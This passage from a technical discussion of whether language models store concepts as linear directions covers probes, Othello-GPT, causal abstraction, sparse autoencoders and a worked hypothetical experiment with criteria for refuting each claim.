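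A linear probe can't detect when exactly one of two conditions holds (their exclusive-or) if the activation contains only the two conditions. Let a and b be 1 when the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and let the activation be (a, b). For any weights, the probe's outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as its outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two can't both be above a threshold while the last two are both below it. Adding a small third entry that is nonzero only when both conditions hold makes the exclusive-or linearly readable. If the activation is (a, b, 0.1ab), a probe with weights (1, 1, −20) outputs 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

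A third entry like this could easily arise by accident. A single neuron that responds only when both conditions hold would produce it, and so would a small change in one feature's vector whenever the other is present. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can combine many of these faint signals. It could therefore read out the combination almost perfectly even if the model has no feature for it.

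This gives probes another way to fail on new texts. If every training text begins with "Bob", "contains not" and the exclusive-or have the same labels, so a probe can't tell them apart. On texts that begin with "Alice", their labels are opposite. Bürger and colleagues' second truth vector, whose sign flips under negation, stores a combination of this kind. Most probes don't fail this badly when an unrelated condition changes, presumably because the accidental combinations account for much less of the variation in the activations than the conditions themselves.

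### Black and white, mine and yours

In the field's best-known reversal, a small transformer trained on Othello at first appeared to be a counterexample to linearity. Othello players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The model saw only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a nonlinear probe could read the colour of each square from the model's activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

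Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The table shows the accuracy at the worst and best layers:

| Probe | Labels | Worst layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | Not specified | 33.9% | 37.0% |
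| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A score of 75% for black and white is weak, because a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 73%. This is because about 46% of the squares are empty, averaged over a 60-move game. Garg measured a baseline using disc placement alone and got 0.768 for black and white, slightly more than the linear probe's 0.745. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline is 0.808 and the probe reaches 0.986. Since the moves determine the board completely, the highest possible score is 1, so the probe recovers about 93% of the possible gain over the baseline.

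The two sets of labels are related by an exclusive-or, since a disc is black if exactly one of "it is mine" and "white is to move" is true. A nonlinear probe can compute the disc's color from these two conditions, which explains how it could succeed with black and white. The model apparently tracks whose turn it is, because some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves. Yet linear probes could not decode the exclusive-or, so the accidental exclusive-ors found in Llama 2 13B don't appear in every model.

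### When a new label is a discovery

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argues that the episode shows the hypothesis's predictive power, not that he and his colleagues rescued it by redefining the concept. The published evidence had pointed to a nonlinear representation, but someone who trusted the hypothesis had a reason to keep looking for a linear one.

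That argument would also justify continuing the search indefinitely. No result could count against linearity if researchers defined the concept as whatever the best linear probe detects. Trying many labels also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 labels each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

"Mine" and "yours" are different because the rules of the game define them without reference to the activations, and because they led to correct predictions about things other than probe accuracy. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier nonlinear method, which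 adjusts the activations by several steps of gradient descent, left 0.12 errors. The intervention shows that the model uses its representation of the board, but the nonlinear method worked almost as well. The evidence favours the linear description because adding a single vector was enough. The same kind of edit could also erase a disc, leaving only 0.02 errors.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later tested whether the model had a second copy of the board. It trained a linear probe for each square, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the directions the probes used and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, though a linear probe would not detect a nonlinear one. The result for truth is much less clear, because Ying and colleagues could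 remove one general direction after another and still find more.

Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven models of different designs on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. They found that the models learned the layout of the board and represented it similarly. The board representation is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small network, but this result does not test the "mine" and "yours" labels.

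A new label for a concept that failed a linearity test is therefore justified when researchers fix it before looking at fresh data and it predicts the result of another experiment. Describing the weekday circle as seven separate yes-or-no features meets this standard, because it implies that no ordinary text should produce a representation between two days. Relabeling a failed concept as "several concepts" does not meet the standard if the new label makes no further prediction.

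### Nonlinear maps that fit anything

Linear methods may be too restrictive, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using nonlinear methods to find a concept in whatever form the model stores it.

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model does this, researchers look for the part of its activation that holds the result of the first step. They replace that part with its value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. If the model now answers "Kristi", the swap has had the effect it should have under the algorithm.

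The part of an activation that holds an intermediate result need not correspond to particular entries. Researchers fit a reversible map that transforms the activation, swap some entries of the transformed activation, and then reverse the map. If they allow only rotations, they assume that the intermediate result lies in a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation produces each possible output. Under these assumptions, a flexible map can identify the input text from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and return an activation that leads to the required answer.

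The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about the mango. Nonlinear maps made the swaps work perfectly in models with random weights, which can't do the task, and less well in the two smallest trained models, which never learned it. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted it almost perfectly at every step, including before training. The linear map's success roughly tracked the model's success at the task.

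The linear map seems to detect when the model acquires the skill, which is some evidence for linearity. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this view but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map can perform part of the task.

Another of their results suggests a remedy. The nonlinear map failed when the names in the test sentences didn't appear in the training sentences. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model stores the intermediate result. A nonlinear method that beats a linear one is therefore evidence against linearity only if it also works on new material and fails on an untrained network.

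### Fixing the claim in advance

The definition by Lee and colleagues makes claims about linearity refutable by fixing the model, layer, concept, distribution of texts and tolerated error in advance. Formally, the concept is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average of ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation for text x, y(x) is the concept's correct value, ℓ measures the error, and ε is the tolerance. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is simply the error rate. This half of the definition covers readability, which Lee and colleagues call formation. The other half, use, is the separate test by intervention.

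The definition covers very different studies, since y(x) can be a label, a number, or a whole vector, as in the work on relations between countries and capitals. But a claim can still pass too easily. With 400 texts and 4,096 entries per activation, some linear function will almost always fit any labels exactly. The average therefore has to be over the whole distribution, and researchers can estimate it only with texts they didn't use for fitting. If 98% of the subjects are singular, a readout that always outputs "singular" meets a tolerance of 2%. The exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" in Llama 2 13B would also pass the readability test. A good claim should therefore name a baseline to beat and say whether it covers one layer or any of several, so that researchers don't respond to a failure at layer 10 by searching the other layers.

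Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify the mathematical object as well. Their example is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which used the same list of numbers in two ways. The study added it to activations, which depends on its length, and removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the line it defines. Both interventions worked, but if one had failed, that would not have refuted the claim behind the other.

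Broad verdicts on the strong claim have the same problem. Braun calls it "almost certainly false" for language models, but the version Braun rejects requires all features to be linear, universal, scalable and disentangled. Either a single curved feature or a direction that works in one model but not another would refute this version, but only the curved feature bears on whether features are directions.

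### Statistical tests and their standards

A statistical test checks whether a result is stronger than expected by chance. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Guo and colleagues, who checked whether embeddings combine attributes such as gender, age and occupation by addition. The embeddings fit this additive pattern more closely than they did when the researchers paired them with attributes at random. In another test from that year, Reizinger and colleagues found that linear readouts of image models could predict attributes such as an object's size better than chance.

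Both results are evidence against a particular alternative, but they don't establish linearity. A concept stored along a curve can also beat random pairings, because a straight line often captures part of a curve. Lee and colleagues add that these tests need strong assumptions about what activations would look like without linear structure. For example, showing that activations don't follow a multivariate normal distribution reveals very little about whether concepts are directions.

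*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) reports a test that linearity could fail more visibly. If a steering vector encodes a concept, Shukla reasons, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, and no rate was significantly above chance. Vectors found by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, yet they were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

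If an autoencoder has 16,384 directions, a random choice of 20 would include the right one 0.12% of the time, or about once in 950 concepts. With so many concepts, a recovery rate of even 5% would have been easy to detect, so a small sample doesn't explain the failure.

But the test assumes that sparse autoencoders are a fair standard, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, ran a steering vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) through an autoencoder for the same Gemma model, then did the same with a vector of zeros, which encodes nothing. Four of the five strongest features were the same, and the strongest had a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros. The autoencoder adds constants to its inputs to cancel out components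 that normal activations always contain. A steering vector is made by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes those components, so the constants dominate the result.

The subtraction causes a second problem. Suppose two features have the values 3 and 1 on texts that show a behaviour, and 1 and 4 on texts that don't. The difference is 2 for the first feature and −3 for the second, but an autoencoder can't assign negative values, so the larger change is lost. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the active features were stronger on the texts without the behaviour. A negative change in one feature can also look like a positive change in another that points in roughly the opposite direction. Mayne and colleagues found this with two features whose directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82.

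How badly this affects Shukla's result depends on how each comparison was made. The constants distort the output of the autoencoder's encoder but don't affect the angle between a steering vector and a feature's direction, so the near-perpendicular vectors need another explanation. One possible explanation is that the autoencoder's feature represents the concept poorly. In *AxBench*, the benchmark that supplied many of Shukla's concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering, while difference-in-means directions were among the best detectors. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), 90 autoencoders trained on three models showed only a weak rank correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered.

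Shukla's experiment therefore tests two assumptions at once, that steering vectors encode concepts and that the autoencoder has the right direction for each concept. The result shows that at least one is false. To find out which, one could build a small network with known feature directions, train an autoencoder on it, and check whether the test recovers a feature when the steering vector is known to be correct. Until then, the result is a strong reason not to interpret a steering vector through an autoencoder, but only weak evidence against linear representations.

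### One test from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model keeps track of who has an object. The test uses short stories in which Ann and Ben give, lend, sell or steal a key, and half the stories end with Ann holding it. The model answers "Who has the key?" correctly 97% of the time. Always choosing the person named last would give the right answer 60% of the time. Before looking at any activations, the researcher claims that a linear function of the layer 15 activations at the story's final full stop can be used to classify who has the key with at most 5% error.

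The researcher trains a linear and a nonlinear probe on stories about gifts and loans, then tests them on stories about sales and thefts. The researcher then trains another linear probe on all four kinds of story and tests it on unseen stories of each kind. The nonlinear probe gets only 61% on an untrained copy of the model, so it can't do much of the tracking by itself. The table gives four invented results.

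| Linear, new kinds of story | Nonlinear, new kinds of story | Linear, trained on all kinds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98% | 98% | The claim passes, and one direction carries over |
| 70% | 72% | 97% | The claim passes, but gifts and loans did not identify the right direction |
| 70% | 96% | 71% | The claim fails, and the activation holds the answer in another form |
| 61% | 62% | 63% | The claim fails, but this activation may not hold the answer at all |

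Only the third result is evidence for a nonlinear representation. In the second, the model might have one direction that was confounded with something else in the training stories, or separate directions for different kinds of story. The fourth refutes the claim as stated, but the model may compute who has the key at a later layer, or only when it processes the question.

After the first result, the researcher has to test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Probe weights can be poor for steering, so the researcher instead computes the difference between the average activations for stories where Ann holds the key and stories where Ben does. In 1,000 new stories about sales and thefts that end with Ann holding the key, the researcher sets the component along that difference to its average value in Ben's stories. The answer changes to "Ben" in 88% of cases. Copying the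 whole activation from a matching story about Ben changes it in 92%, and an equally large change along a random direction does so in 3%. After subtracting the random baseline, the edit therefore has (88 − 3) / (92 − 3), or 96%, of the effect of copying the whole activation. Answers about the key's colour change in only 2% of cases, so the edit is also fairly specific.

If the edit had changed only 6% of the answers, the direction would have been readable but almost unused. But if copying the whole activation had also changed only 6% of them, the experiment would show nothing about the direction, because the model would be getting its answer from somewhere else.

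After the third result, the researcher would need a nonlinear edit, with the safeguards that the results of Sutter and colleagues suggest. Suppose an edit fitted on stories about gifts and loans changes 85% of answers in stories about sales and thefts with new names, no linear edit changes more than 10%, and the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the model. That would be a counterexample to linearity for this model and layer. A defender could still propose another label, such as whether the person named first has the key. If Ann comes first in only half the stories, the old label combines this one with the order of the names, just as black and white in Othello combine "mine" with whose turn it is. The defender would then have to show that the new label works on fresh stories, both for reading and for intervening.

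### What would refute each claim

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Nearest result so far | Escape still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claim: some features are directions | Every proposed direction fails a fair test of use | None, and the Othello directions of Nanda and colleagues passed | Untested features may still be directions |
| Strong claim: all or nearly all features are directions | For "all", one feature that the model uses and that is not a direction; for "nearly all", many such features in a representative sample | The onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks | Language models may not use such codes, or only rarely |
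| Addition and scaling | In ordinary text, two features together don't give the sum of their vectors, or a more intense feature points in a new direction | Hewitt's steering vectors, which break both rules | The model may never produce such vectors itself |
| One-dimensional features | A feature in use that no rotation splits into independent or mutually exclusive parts | The weekday circles of Engels and colleagues | Each day may be a feature of its own |
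| Low-dimensional features | A single feature that needs more dimensions than a limit set in advance | None | Nobody has agreed on a limit |
| Linear storage | No sum of a fixed number of features reproduces the activations within a stated error | The part of activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct | A better method might find the sum |
| Linear readout | A nonlinear probe works on new contexts, and no linear probe does, even when trained on them | Black and white in Othello | A new label, which succeeded in this case |
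| Constant displacement | Pairs for one concept differ in unrelated directions | Things and their parts, in the word-pair tests of Park and colleagues | The label may cover several relations |
| Formation and use, as defined by Lee and colleagues | Readout error exceeds the tolerance, or changing the direction has no effect where copying the whole activation does | The gain-and-loss direction of Walsh and Barkett, which barely moved the typical bet | The model may use it at another layer or for another task |
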